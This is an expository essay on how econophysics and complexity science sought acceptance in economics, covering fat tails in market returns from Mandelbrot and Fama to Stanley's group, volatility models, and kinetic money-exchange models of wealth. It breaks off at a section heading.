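# Econophysics, complexity science and other scientific migrations that struggled for acceptance

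## What econophysics and complexity science are

Econophysics is the study of economic and financial data with the concepts and methods of statistical physics, mostly by people who trained as physicists. They have studied the size of stock price movements, the distribution of wealth and the way large orders move prices. Complexity science is wider. Researchers from many disciplines study systems, such as ecosystems, cities and economies, whose large-scale behaviour arises from many interacting parts. Definitions of a complex system vary. In *Econophysics*, the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2019) prefers to define it as a system in which small changes may, with some probability, have disproportionately large effects.

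In both movements, researchers from one discipline (here called migrants) worked on problems that another discipline (the host field) already studied. The host field for econophysics is economics, including academic finance, and for the physicists who turned to social networks it was sociology. Economists and sociologists ignored or rejected much of the migrants' work but adopted some of it.

People who recruit for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, study these cases because they also want to attract researchers from other disciplines. The cases provide about thirty years of evidence on which outside work a field ends up using.

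### Statistical mechanics and the habit of leaving out detail

Statistical mechanics derives the large-scale properties of matter, such as pressure and temperature, from the behaviour of enormous numbers of atoms, without following any single atom. James Clerk Maxwell, Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs developed it in the second half of the nineteenth century. Its central result is the probability of finding a system, or a part of one, in a state with energy E:

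P(E) = c · e^(−E/T)

Here T is the temperature and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Victor Yakovenko (2007), in *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to*, derives this briefly by dividing the system in two. The energies of the two parts add and their probabilities multiply, and only an exponential function turns a sum into a product in this way. The argument requires a large number of parts that exchange some quantity without creating or destroying it, but it does not depend on what the parts are made of.

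Applying statistical mechanics to people was a natural step for physicists. Boltzmann suggested in 1905 that the method might apply to society, and physics had already borrowed from the study of society. According to Yakovenko, the popularity of statistics on births, deaths and marriages strongly influenced Maxwell.

The modern confidence that details can be ignored comes from the study of phase transitions, in which matter reorganises abruptly. Liquid and vapour differ in density, but the difference vanishes at one temperature and pressure, called the critical point. Just below the critical temperature Tc, the difference is proportional to |T − Tc|^β, with β about 0.33. The exponent is the same for xenon, which has its critical point at 17 °C, and neon, which has its at −229 °C. More surprisingly, as Quentin Rodriguez recounts in *Idealizations and Analogies* (2021), the same exponent describes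 how certain magnets lose their magnetisation as they heat up, and how some two-metal alloys lose the regular arrangement of their atoms. Physicists call it universality when very different systems obey the same quantitative laws near a phase transition.

The explanation, called the renormalization group, dates from the 1970s. The physicist starts with a model of the interacting parts, averages away everything below a certain length, and repeats the process on the result many times. Models that began with quite different interactions converge on the same limit, and the exponents depend only on that limit. For systems whose parts interact over short distances, the limit depends only on the number of spatial dimensions and the number of components in the quantity that measures order (one for a density difference, three for a magnet free to point in any direction).

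This gave physicists a principled reason to favour crude models. The Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down and influence their neighbours, failed to explain why iron is magnetic. But it predicts the exponents of real fluids and magnets because it shares those two features with them. This justification applies only near a critical point, and even there it does not cover everything. The critical temperature, for example, depends on the details, as xenon and neon show.

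Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, applies such a model to a restaurant whose customers prefer a busy room. A customer who values the meal at h in an empty room goes in if h > p − Jφ, where p is the price, φ the share of seats taken and J the strength of the taste for company. The share of seats taken must then satisfy φ = P(h > p − Jφ). For example, the meal might cost 45 euros, and customers might value it at between 20 and 40 euros in an empty room and 30 euros more in a full one. Nobody then has a reason to enter an empty room, but if the room is full, even the least keen customer values the meal at 50 euros and stays. Price and tastes are the same in both cases, so whether the room is empty or full depends only on its history. The equation for φ is that of a variant of the Ising model, and Bouchaud notes that researchers on social influence have rediscovered it many times.

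Gilles Daniel and Didier Sornette wrote in *Econophysics* (2008) that econophysicists were working in the hope that universality, the property that justifies crude models in physics, also holds in economics and finance. They added that the value of this strategy had yet to be validated.

### Power laws and tail exponents

Many quantities have a typical size. Adult men in the United States are mostly around 180 cm tall, and the tallest man on record was 4.8 times the height of the shortest. City populations vary far more widely. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Mark Newman compared New York, with 8 million people in the 2000 census, to Duffield, Virginia, with 52, a ratio of more than 150,000.

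City sizes roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls as x to a fixed negative power:

P(size > x) = a / x^ζ

The number ζ is the tail exponent. With ζ = 1, roughly the value for cities, doubling the size halves the chance of exceeding it. With ζ = 3, doubling the size divides the chance by eight. Extreme events are therefore more common when the exponent is smaller.

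Researchers find an exponent close to 3 for daily stock returns, which implies far more large movements than the bell-shaped Gaussian curve does. In *Power Laws in Economics*, the economist Xavier Gabaix (2016) compares price movements of ten standard deviations with movements of two, which occur on an ordinary bad or good day. The larger movement is 5³ = 125 times rarer under the power law and about 10²² times rarer under the Gaussian, which means it would practically never happen. In a market of about 1,000 stocks, one of them makes a ten-standard-deviation movement just about every day.

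Exponents cause confusion partly because writers define them differently. The tail exponent describes the chance of exceeding a given size, but some writers, including Newman, quote the exponent for the chance of being near that size. The second exponent is larger by one, so the same data on American firms give 1.06 or 2.06. The tail exponent also determines which averages exist. If it is below 2, the variance is infinite, and statistical methods that rely on the variance stop working.

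Researchers disagree more about what a power law implies about its cause. Physicists knew power laws from critical points, so a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes looked to many of them like a sign of collective behaviour. But the line alone is not enough to identify the cause, because many different mechanisms produce power laws, which Newman reports as the conventional view. Gabaix explains, for example, that firm sizes settle into a power law without any interaction between firms if the firms grow and shrink by random percentages, with the same average and spread for large and small firms, and have a minimum size.

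"Universality" also has a looser meaning in finance. When researchers divide the returns of large and small stocks by their standard deviations, the distributions fall on one curve, which Gabaix calls a type of universality. The regularity is real, but nobody has derived it from a shared limit as physicists did for fluids and magnets. Some physicists reject the word altogether. Joseph McCauley, in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, put tail exponents in finance between roughly 2 and 7, depending on the market, and saw no reason to expect universality in social or economic behaviour.

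### Two meanings of equilibrium

Economists and physicists both lean heavily on the word equilibrium, and they mean different things by it.

In economic equilibrium, no agent expects to gain by changing its decision rule. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008), by the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the economist John Geanakoplos, sets out the assumptions of the standard model. Every agent is too small to affect prices and does as well as it can at the prices it faces, supply equals demand for every good, and agents understand the world. In the financial version of the theory, agents know a branching tree of possible events, such as good and bad harvests, and the probability of each branch, and they have a plan for every one. Prices can therefore drop sharply when bad news arrives without anyone changing their plan.

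In statistical equilibrium, the distribution over a system's configurations no longer changes, though the parts keep moving. In a closed room, for example, every air molecule constantly changes speed, but the share at each speed stays the same.

An economy can be in statistical equilibrium without being in the equilibrium of game theory, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, if people hand each other random sums of money, the distribution of money can settle down, although any of them would do better to stop paying. *Thermal Macroeconomics* (2024), an attempt to build a theory of whole economies on the model of thermodynamics, warns that the two kinds of equilibrium are different. Conversely, an economy of perfectly rational agents may grow and change forever, so that its distributions never settle.

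When a physicist calls a crashing market "out of equilibrium", an economist can fairly reply that equilibrium models have crashes too. Farmer and Geanakoplos give an example from the mortgage crisis of 2007. If the standard model is extended to include loans against collateral, lenders in equilibrium ask for too little collateral in good times and too much after alarming news, which is much of what happened. Power laws cause a similar misunderstanding. Since energies in physical equilibrium follow an exponential distribution, physicists tend to take a power law as evidence of disequilibrium. That inference is unsafe in economics, where different constraints could produce a power law in statistical equilibrium. It also has no direct bearing on whether agents could do better.

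Economists and econophysicists have a substantive disagreement about how long an economy takes to reach equilibrium. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved that an economic equilibrium exists under certain conditions. Their proofs do not show how an economy gets there, and the obvious procedure, raising the prices of scarce goods and lowering those of goods in surplus, can make prices cycle without settling. Bouchaud objects that economists usually assume the economy reaches its new equilibrium immediately after every shock, whereas large interacting systems in physics may take extremely long to reach equilibrium or never reach it.

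Farmer and Geanakoplos have some evidence that markets can be slow to remove profitable opportunities. A trading signal from Prediction Company, where Farmer had worked, had a correlation of about 14% with price movements two weeks ahead in 1975, and still about 4% in 1998. If traders acted quickly, the correlation should have vanished long before. However, this is only one signal, and the firm had developed it because it worked on data from the 1990s, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical opportunity lasts. Bouchaud concedes that there is "no smoking gun" for the non-equilibrium models he favours.

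### A short chronology

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot argued in 1963 that speculative prices make far more extreme movements than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Physicists developed the theory of scaling and renormalization between 1966 and the early 1970s. According to Bouchaud's *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026), that work made it natural to look for universality in markets.

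In 1987 Per Bak and two colleagues proposed self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems drift to a critical point without anyone tuning them. That September the physicists Philip Anderson and David Pines and the economist Kenneth Arrow held a meeting at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, on the economy as a complex system. Physicists began moving into finance in larger numbers in the early 1990s, at trading firms as well as universities. Daniel and Sornette attribute the influx to the large amounts of data becoming available, a shortage of jobs in physics, and the chance to apply methods for studying systems of many particles.

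The physicist Eugene Stanley introduced the word "econophysics" at a conference in Calcutta in 1995. It appeared in print in 1996, in a paper by Stanley and colleagues in the physics journal *Physica A*. Daniel and Sornette date the word to around 1994. Workshops followed in Budapest in 1997 and Palermo in 1998, and a textbook in 1999. The early work was mostly on financial markets, and three influential papers in 2000 extended the field to the distribution of money and wealth.

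Network science in its current form dates from 1998, when Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published a model of "small-world" networks, in which a few shortcuts connect distant members. Many physicists took up the subject over the next few years.

### What counts as acceptance

Four checkable signs of acceptance are that researchers in the host field cite the work, its leading journals publish it, its teachers use it, and practitioners such as traders and central bankers rely on it.

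A field can gain some forms of acceptance without others. A paper may collect hundreds of citations from other physicists and almost none from economists, so it matters who cites it. Econophysicists' findings reached an economics journal under an economist's name when Gabaix published his survey in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, a journal of the American Economic Association, and credited "econophysicists" with measuring a host of power laws in the stock market. Yakovenko judged that mainstream economics had not yet accepted econophysics, even though a standard reference work, the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, had given it an entry. Most econophysicists were publishing in physics journals, and one of the best, *Physical Review Letters*, sometimes rejected their papers because "it is not physics".

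Teaching is probably the slowest of the four to change. In 2019, Bouchaud was still calling for universities to create courses that combine physics and economics from an early stage. He said econophysics had had "very little" impact on mainstream economics, but noted that the Bank of England and the OECD used agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many individual agents that follow rules and interact. Use by practitioners needs a separate check, because a bank that hires physicists has not necessarily adopted econophysics. Daniel and Sornette attribute Wall Street's demand for physicists to their training, data-driven approach and pragmatic sense of theory, which a bank can want without any interest in universality.

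## Fat tails in market returns, a finding made twice

The best-known result in econophysics is that large price movements are far more common than they would be under a normal (Gaussian) distribution, a pattern called fat tails. Physicists published it in the 1990s, using more data than anyone before them. But Mandelbrot had reported fat tails in cotton prices in 1963, and the economist Eugene Fama had confirmed them in American stocks by 1965. The physicists' estimate of how fat the tails are did differ from the earlier ones, which matters because the standard measure of financial risk makes sense only if the tails are not too fat.

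### Cotton prices and stable distributions

In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier modelled prices as a random walk with independent, normal steps. The usual justification is the central limit theorem. A day's price change is the sum of many smaller changes, and a sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal if each has the same finite variance. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.)

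Economists had long known that a normal curve fit price changes poorly. Mandelbrot's *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963) credits Wesley Mitchell with noticing this in 1915. A common response was to find a cause for each extreme movement and drop that movement from the data before fitting the curve. Mandelbrot objected that there may be no gap between the extreme movements and the rest, so it is unclear where to stop dropping them.

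Mandelbrot was studying the distribution of income when the economist Hendrik Houthakker drew his attention to price changes. Mandelbrot used daily cotton prices in New York from 1900 to 1905, a daily American index from 1944 to 1958, and monthly New York prices from 1880 to 1940. For each set he plotted, on logarithmic axes, the share of price changes larger than a given size. The curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly by a sideways shift. Monthly changes looked like a scaled-up version of daily ones, and between 1900 and 1950 the daily changes had become smaller while their distribution kept its shape. A theoretical curve with a tail exponent of 1.7 matched the data closely. Mandelbrot judged the match by eye and advised readers to check it by tracing the curve on a transparency and sliding it over the data.

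The curve is one of the stable distributions, a family that the mathematician Paul Lévy described in the 1920s. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has a distribution of the same shape, apart from position and scale. The sum of n draws is n^(1/α) times as spread out as a single draw, where α is greater than 0 and at most 2. For example, the price change over 20 trading days is 4.5 times as spread out as the change over one day if α is 2, and 5.8 times if α is 1.7. The normal distribution is the case α = 2. All the others have power-law tails with exponent α.

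The variance is infinite when the exponent is below 2 because the largest movements add too much to it. In a power-law tail, movements of about size x occur with a frequency proportional to x^(−α−1), and each contributes x² to the variance. If α is below 2, the combined contribution of all movements up to size L grows as L^(2−α). With α = 1.7 this is L^0.3, so the total doubles with every tenfold increase in L, without limit. With α = 3, the contributions shrink fast enough for the total to settle. Any actual sample has a finite variance, but it depends heavily on the largest movements so far and tends to rise as more data come in. Mandelbrot calculated the variance of cotton price changes over longer and longer periods, and it did not settle.

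Prices in such a market jump, so traders cannot always deal at the price they choose. The economist Sidney Alexander had proposed buying whenever the market rose 5% and selling whenever it fell 5%, and had calculated the profits as if a trader could deal at exactly those levels. Mandelbrot pointed out that a jumping price skips over them. The trader buys at a higher price and sells at a lower one than Alexander assumed, so the profit might be an illusion. Stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level, fail for the same reason.

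Mandelbrot proposed no mechanism and admitted that he did not know why one could describe large movements simply by extrapolating from ordinary ones.

### Fama's test on stocks

Fama was a doctoral student at the University of Chicago when Mandelbrot visited to give seminars. Fama recalls in his memoir, *My Life in Finance*, that he learned about stable distributions on walks around the campus with Mandelbrot. For his thesis he tested them on the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, using about 1,200 to 1,700 daily price changes for each, mostly from late 1957 to September 1962.

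In *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, Fama (1965) found fat tails in the price changes of all 30 stocks he studied. He calculated that if price changes were normally distributed, a given stock would move by more than five standard deviations about once every 7,000 years. In the data, this happened about once every three or four years.

The evidence for stable distributions in particular was weaker. Fama estimated α in three ways and concluded that it averaged about 1.9, but each method had serious problems:

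- He measured how fast the spread of price changes grew with the number of days, and solved the n^(1/α) rule for α. For nine of the 30 stocks the average answer was above 2, which is impossible for a stable distribution.
- He tracked how the sample variance grew as he added data. For American Tobacco this gave values of α from 0.46 to 18.54, depending on where he started and stopped.
- He looked for the point at which the data departed from a normal curve, and judged by eye what value of α that implied. He could not simply read α off the slope of the tail, because with α = 1.9 the slope approaches its final value only in about the most extreme 1 in 2,000 price changes. None of his samples was that large.

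Fama considered the combined results conclusive evidence that the exponent was below 2, which would make the variance infinite. The results support fat tails more strongly than they support infinite variance.

Infinite variance would have undermined the new theory of investment. In the 1950s the economist Harry Markowitz had proposed measuring a portfolio's risk by the variance of its return. In his theory, an efficient portfolio has the highest expected return for a given variance. But if stock returns have infinite variance, so does the return on a diversified stock portfolio, and investors cannot use variance to compare the risk of different portfolios. Least-squares regression, economists' standard way of fitting a line to data, also assumes finite variance. Fama (1963), in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis*, warned that much past research on speculative prices might be of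 doubtful value if Mandelbrot was right.

Diversification would still have worked. If an investor divides money equally among n independent stocks with the same distribution, the spread of the portfolio's return is n^(1/α − 1) times that of a single stock. For 100 stocks this is 0.10 if returns are normal and 0.11 if α is 1.9, a difference that few investors would notice. Fama worked out a version of portfolio theory using other measures of spread. For describing data, he recommended the average absolute distance from the mean, which is finite as long as α is above 1 and fluctuated much less in his samples.

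### Why economists went back to the normal distribution

Several leading economists followed Mandelbrot at first. Daniel and Sornette list Merton Miller, Fama and Richard Roll at Chicago, Paul Samuelson at MIT and Thomas Sargent at Carnegie Mellon. Paul Cootner and Clive Granger opposed him, arguing that statisticians had a well-developed theory for the normal distribution but none for the other stable distributions. Fama had already said this was probably the most important shortcoming of Mandelbrot's hypothesis. Mathematicians had an explicit formula for the probability density in only three cases, and without one it was very hard to work out the likely error in an estimate of α.

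Stable distributions also failed to fit the data, which is a better reason to reject them than inconvenience. If daily returns are stable and independent, monthly returns must have the same shape. But as evidence accumulated, it showed that returns over periods longer than a month are closer to normal than daily returns. Daniel and Sornette describe this finding as the final blow to Mandelbrot's proposal. The central limit theorem predicts such a shift toward the normal distribution if daily returns have finite variance.

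In his 1976 textbook *Foundations of Finance*, Fama treated the normal distribution as a good enough approximation for monthly returns, which let him return to measuring risk by the variance. He had left room for this in his 1965 paper, where he conceded that a fat-tailed distribution with a finite variance might also describe the data, and that investors care about the chances of gains and losses of various sizes, whatever the distribution is called.

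Fama gave up the stable model but still accepted that returns have fat tails. When the press later accused finance academics of ignorance about fat tails, he replied in his memoir that they had known about them for about 50 years. Mandelbrot (2001) still described the stable model as a success for cotton and some other commodities, some securities and some interest rates.

### An exponent near 3

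In 1995 the physicists Rosario Mantegna and Eugene Stanley returned to the question in *Nature*. They analyzed about 1.4 million values of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, from 1984 to 1989. Over intervals from one to 1,000 minutes, the middle of the distribution of changes in the index looked like a stable distribution with α of about 1.4. But the tails fell off faster than a stable distribution allows, so the variance was finite.

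Parameswaran Gopikrishnan, Stanley and colleagues then measured the tails more closely. In a 1998 study, they used about 40 million data points on 1,000 American stocks from 1994 and 1995. In a 1999 study, they used about 1.2 million one-minute values of the S&P 500 from 1984 to 1996, together with daily values from 1962 and monthly values from 1926. Both studies found a tail exponent of about 3. In the index, the power law held for returns over up to about four days, and over longer periods the distribution slowly approached a normal distribution.

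The table compares this result with Mandelbrot's exponent for cotton and with the normal distribution. The last column shows the result of extrapolating from the loss a bank exceeds on one day in 100 to the loss it exceeds on one day in 10,000, assuming the power law holds throughout that range.

| Tail | Fall in frequency when the size of the movement doubles | Growth in the loss from 1 day in 100 to 1 day in 10,000 |
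|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 1.7 | about 3-fold | 15 times |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 8-fold | 4.6 times |
| Normal | about 4 × 10^16-fold (from 5 to 10 standard deviations) | 1.6 times |

A bank would therefore badly underestimate its worst losses if it assumed normal returns, and overestimate them about as badly if it used Mandelbrot's exponent for stocks.

The large samples mattered because, as Mandelbrot had pointed out in 1963, the tail of a stable distribution with α between about 1.5 and 2 at first falls more steeply than its exponent implies. A slope of 3 in a small sample is therefore compatible with a stable distribution and an infinite variance. With millions of observations, researchers can look much further into the tail. Returns also approach a normal distribution over longer periods, which is separate evidence against a stable distribution.

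An exponent of 3 also explains the erratic variance of cotton prices, which Fama had called the most impressive piece of evidence for Mandelbrot's hypothesis. If returns have a tail exponent of 3, their squares have a tail exponent of 1.5, so the variance, an average of squares, is finite but hard to estimate. Even if the returns are independent, the typical error for a sample of n returns shrinks only as n^(−1/3). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for normal returns. A sample variance that has not settled after 1,300 days, as in Mandelbrot's test, is weak evidence that the true variance is infinite. But much of Fama's advice about avoiding the variance still applies, because the estimates are unreliable either way.

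Physicists have also considered alternatives to a power law with an exponent of 3. Daniel and Sornette cite work that fits exponential or "stretched exponential" tails instead. A stretched exponential falls more slowly than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law, and it can be hard to distinguish from a power law over the range that data cover. General tests for power laws became part of the later dispute between economists and econophysicists.

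### Volatility clustering and what econometricians had done

The stable model had another flaw, which Mandelbrot identified at the end of his 1963 paper. It treats price changes as independent, but in the cotton data large changes tended to follow large changes, of either sign, and small changes tended to follow small ones. Economists now call this pattern, which Mandelbrot said Houthakker had stressed, volatility clustering, volatility being the typical size of price changes over a given period. After a turbulent day, one can expect a larger price movement than usual but cannot predict its direction. Fama looked for such clustering in his stocks and found only slightly more than chance would produce, so he kept the assumption of independence.

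Volatility that changes over time is enough to produce fat tails. Clark (1971) developed an early version of this idea as a rival to stable distributions and tested it on cotton futures, which are contracts to buy or sell cotton at a later date. Clark proposed that prices evolve faster on some days than on others. Each day's change may be normally distributed, but a mixture of quiet and busy days has more very small and very large changes than a single normal distribution. Other researchers in the 1970s fitted returns with Student's t-distribution, which looks much like the normal in the middle but has power-law tails with an adjustable exponent. This distribution can also arise from mixing normal distributions with different variances.

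In 1982 the economist Robert Engle introduced a model of clustering known as ARCH (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), in which today's variance depends on the size of yesterday's surprise. In its simplest form,

σ²(today) = c + a · r²(yesterday)

where σ² is the variance, r is the return, and c and a are constants that the econometrician estimates. A large movement in either direction raises the variance for the next day, which makes another large movement more likely. Later versions have a longer memory. ARCH became one of the standard tools of financial econometrics well before physicists arrived in large numbers. The model even generates power-law tails of its own. With normal shocks and a equal to about 0.73, for example, the tail exponent is exactly 3.

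Economists had also measured the tails directly. In 1991 Dennis Jansen and Casper de Vries estimated the tail exponent of daily stock returns using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations in a sample. Their estimates were above 2, which implies a finite variance. Economists therefore had evidence against Mandelbrot's infinite variance several years before Mantegna and Stanley published.

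The economist Blake LeBaron questioned how much the physicists' graphs proved. In 2001 he showed that a fairly simple model with randomly changing volatility could produce apparent power laws and apparently long-lasting correlations in samples as large as the real market data.

Returns can appear to follow a power law even when they don't. Suppose that returns are normal on any given day but that volatility varies, so that its logarithm is itself normal with a standard deviation of 0.7. Volatility is then within a factor of two of its median on about two days in three. The resulting distribution has no power-law tail, and every power of the return has a finite average. Yet movements of more than ten standard deviations are only about 16 times rarer than movements of more than five, which is the ratio that a power law with exponent 4 would give. The probability falls faster for still larger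 movements, but a researcher would need an enormous sample to see this.

LeBaron's result does little to undermine the risk estimates, because a bank needs to know how often large losses occur, and either description may be good enough for that within the range of the data. But the result weakens any argument that infers a mechanism from the graph, because changing volatility can also produce what looks like a power law.

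### What the physicists added

Bouchaud's 2026 account of Mandelbrot's legacy makes the best case for the physicists. He accepts that the stable hypothesis fails in detail and that real tails are thinner than it predicts, but he thinks econophysicists inherited Mandelbrot's way of working. They look at the whole distribution over many time scales, take the awkward features of the data seriously, and use simple models to find possible mechanisms without first deriving them from rational behaviour. He describes the early work in finance as measuring before modelling.

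This is a fair description of what Gopikrishnan and colleagues did, and their measurements were an advance. They could follow the distribution from one minute to a month and see where it began to change shape, which was impossible with Fama's five years of daily prices. But Bouchaud also calls the normal distribution a "dogma" that Mandelbrot attacked. By the late 1960s, that no longer described what finance academics believed about the data, though it is a fairer criticism of some of their models. The Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, published in 1973, assumes normal returns with constant volatility. Traders charge more for protection against extreme movements than the formula implies, and Bouchaud notes that the same pattern is visible in Bachelier's data from 1900.

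Physicists also extended the work on volatility. The correlation between the sizes of price movements fades slowly, often roughly as a power law, whereas in the simplest ARCH model it fades exponentially. Emmanuel Bacry, Jean-François Muzy and a colleague responded with the multifractal random walk, which borrows from the study of turbulence, where bursts of activity also occur on many scales at once. In this model each return is a normal shock multiplied by the current volatility, and the logarithm of volatility has very long-lasting correlations. The structure is close to that of the econometricians' models, but the specific pattern of memory is new. Later models, called rough volatility, let volatility vary more jaggedly than an ordinary random walk. Bouchaud presents them as a revival of an idea Mandelbrot had in the 1960s and says that they change how short-dated options are priced.

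The claim that price changes follow one universal law has weaker support. Bouchaud reported in 2019 that daily changes in American stock prices, in the cost of insuring the same companies' debt, and in the volatility implied by options on the same stocks all had tail exponents of about 3.5, once he divided each by its own volatility. But all three data sets cover the same companies over the same three years, 2011 to 2013, so they reflect many of the same shocks. In the same article, he acknowledged that the econophysics of the mid-1990s overlapped with the work of financial econometricians at the time.

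Bouchaud's most distinctive claim is that most large price jumps have no identifiable public news behind them, and that markets generate much of their own volatility through feedback between traders. Economists and physicists have explored this possibility of feedback with agent-based models. An economist can reply that the news may be private or hard to measure. Bouchaud answers that a trader with private information has every reason to avoid making the price jump. That is a good point about deliberate trading on private information, but it does not cover public information that researchers failed to record, or news whose importance traders recognised only later.

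Mandelbrot had left the cause of fat tails open. The most direct attempt to explain the exponent of 3 came in 2003, when the economist Xavier Gabaix and the physicists Gopikrishnan, Stanley and Vasiliki Plerou proposed that large price movements come from the trades of large investment institutions. The sizes of these institutions follow a power law, and the exponent for returns depends on how the institutions trade to limit their costs.

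## Models of wealth as random money exchange

Physicists who studied market returns mostly measured first and looked for mechanisms afterwards. Several of those who turned to wealth began with a mechanism, the collision of molecules in a gas, in which energy passes from one molecule to the other but their total energy stays the same. Kinetic exchange models treat money like this energy, so when two people meet, money passes from one to the other without changing their combined total.

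### Random payments between identical people

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, simulated the simplest version:

1. Every agent starts with the same amount of money.
2. The computer picks two agents at random, and one of the two at random to pay the other.
3. It draws a random amount. If the payer has that much, the money changes hands, and otherwise nothing happens.
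4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.

The amounts first spread out evenly around the starting value. Since nobody can go below zero, agents then pile up near the bottom, while a lucky few keep moving up. Eventually the distribution settles to

P(m) = (1/T) · e^(−m/T)

where T is the average money per agent. This is the formula for energy in a gas, with money in place of energy and average money in place of temperature.

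Suppose T is 100. The share of agents with more than m is e^(−m/100), so about 39% hold less than 50 and about 5% hold more than 300. That top 5% has about 20% of all the money, and the bottom 39% has about 9%. The agents are identical, and over a long enough time each holds 100 on average, so the inequality at any moment is due entirely to chance.

The mechanism is easiest to see if every payment is exactly 1. About 1% of agents then have nothing at any given time and cannot pay when their turn comes, so an agent with money pays slightly more often than it receives. In the settled state, as many agents move up from each level of wealth as drop back to it from the level above, so each level must hold about 1% fewer agents than the level below. Because this percentage is the same at every level, the distribution is exponential.

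Drăgulescu and Yakovenko got the same exponential curve from three different rules for the size of the payment, and from a version in which agents took turns as firms that borrowed capital, hired workers and sold a product. The result is this robust because each transfer in the basic model is as likely as its reverse. The distribution of money, P(m), then stays constant only if P(m) · P(m′) = P(m − Δ) · P(m′ + Δ) for every payment Δ, and only an exponential satisfies that equation.

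Some plausible rules break the symmetry. One such rule is that the payer hands over a third of their money. If two agents start with 90 each, one payment leaves them with 60 and 120. If the second agent then pays a third back, they have 100 and 80 rather than the original 90 each. Under this rule the distribution is no longer exponential, and very few agents have almost no money.

When Drăgulescu and Yakovenko let agents with an average of 1,000 units of money borrow up to 800, the distribution of money stayed exponential but T rose to 1,800, which means more inequality. Without a limit on debt, the distribution never stabilizes.

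### Saving and investment returns

In the basic model, the most common holding is zero. Chakraborti and Chakrabarti, in *Statistical mechanics of money*, published the same year, objected that nobody trades with all the money they have. In their model, each agent sets aside a fraction λ of its money before a trade, and the pair divides the rest at random. If agents save any money, the most common holding rises above zero, and it approaches the average as λ approaches 1.

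They also reported a break at λ of about 0.45. The most common holding grew as λ^(1/2) below that value and as λ^(1/3) above it, but they could not explain the change. Later work found that the distribution is close to a Gamma distribution, proportional to m^β · e^(−m/θ), with β = 3λ/(1 − λ) and θ a scale set by the average. The most common holding is then 3λ/(1 + 2λ) times the average. This is a smooth curve that runs close to both of their power laws, so there was probably no break.

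Saving at a uniform rate does not produce very large fortunes. The economist Vilfredo Pareto found in the 1890s that the highest incomes and fortunes follow a power law, now called a Pareto tail, but both distributions above fall off exponentially at the top.

Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, got a Pareto tail by adding investment. If everyone trades equally with everyone else, a person's wealth W changes according to

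dW/dt = η · W + J · (W̄ − W)

where η is a random rate of return with variance 2σ², W̄ is average wealth and J is the rate of exchange. Random returns drive fortunes apart, because a given percentage is worth more to someone who is already rich. Exchange pulls everyone back towards the average. Once the two balance, wealth relative to the average has a tail exponent of 1 + J/σ². With the values Bouchaud and Mézard thought reasonable, a σ of 10% and a J of 1% a year, the exponent is 2. If people trade with only a few others, the exponent can fall below 1, and a handful of people then own a substantial fraction of everything, however large the population.

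The table compares the three models for an average of 100. The middle row uses the Gamma approximation.

| Model | Less than 50 | More than 300 | More than 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exchange | 39% | 5% | 1 in 10^13 |
| Random exchange, half of money saved | 14% | 0.2% | practically nobody |
| Exchange plus random returns, exponent 2 | 41% | 4% | 1 in 1,800 |

Random exchange models produce nearly the same distribution of wealth for most of the population whether or not they include investment returns. Only data on the very rich would clearly distinguish the two versions.

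Saving can produce a Pareto tail if people save at different rates. In *Pareto Law in a Kinetic Model of Market with Random Saving Propensity*, Chatterjee, Chakrabarti and Manna (2004) gave each agent a fixed saving rate drawn at random between 0 and 1, and found a tail exponent of about 1. The tail consists of agents who save nearly everything, so they receive money from others but give little back. In *Money in Gas-Like Markets*, 90% of agents save nothing and the rest have random saving rates, which gives an exponential distribution for most people and a power law at the top. This is roughly the shape of real data, but the exponent stays at about 1 for a wide range of saving rates, whereas estimates for real wealth mostly lie between 1 and 2.

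### John Angle's inequality process

In 2005 the economist Thomas Lux pointed out in *Emergent Statistical Wealth Distributions in Simple Monetary Exchange Models* that physicists had reinvented a model the sociologist John Angle had published in the journal *Social Forces* in 1986.

Angle started from archaeological evidence that inequality appears when a community begins to produce more food than it needs. Some of the surplus passes from its producers to others through theft, extortion, taxation, trade or gifts, and wealth helps people capture it. In the model, two people meet at random, a coin toss decides the winner, and the winner takes a fixed share of the loser's wealth. The original version favoured the richer person, but Angle later gave both the same odds. The resulting wealth distribution is close to a Gamma distribution. Chakraborti and Chakrabarti's saving rule becomes Angle's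 if the winner of each trade takes everything that the pair has not saved.

Lux called the episode almost exemplary of the lack of coordination between disciplines. There were other duplications. The physicists Ispolatov, Krapivsky and Redner had published a model equivalent to Angle's in 1998 without knowing of his, and Eleonora Bennati had published ideas similar to Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's in Italian journals from 1988. Mandelbrot had considered the analogy with gas molecules in 1960 and dropped it because it did not give a Pareto tail. The investment mechanism also had a precedent. In 1953 the economist David Champernowne showed that random percentage changes in income produce a power law if income has a lower limit.

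Lux went too far, though, in calling Bouchaud and Mézard's model practically identical to Angle's. Bouchaud and Mézard's model gets its Pareto tail from investment returns, which Angle's model doesn't include.

Physicists credited Angle once they learned of his work. Chakrabarti (2007), in *A Brief History of Economics*, acknowledged that Angle had found the saving ingredient more than a decade before his own group, and econophysicists now cite Angle widely. Economists were harder to persuade. Angle's later paper, *How To Win Acceptance Of The Inequality Process As Economics?*, describes a model that was published as mathematical sociology and adopted as econophysics.

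### The case against exchange-only models

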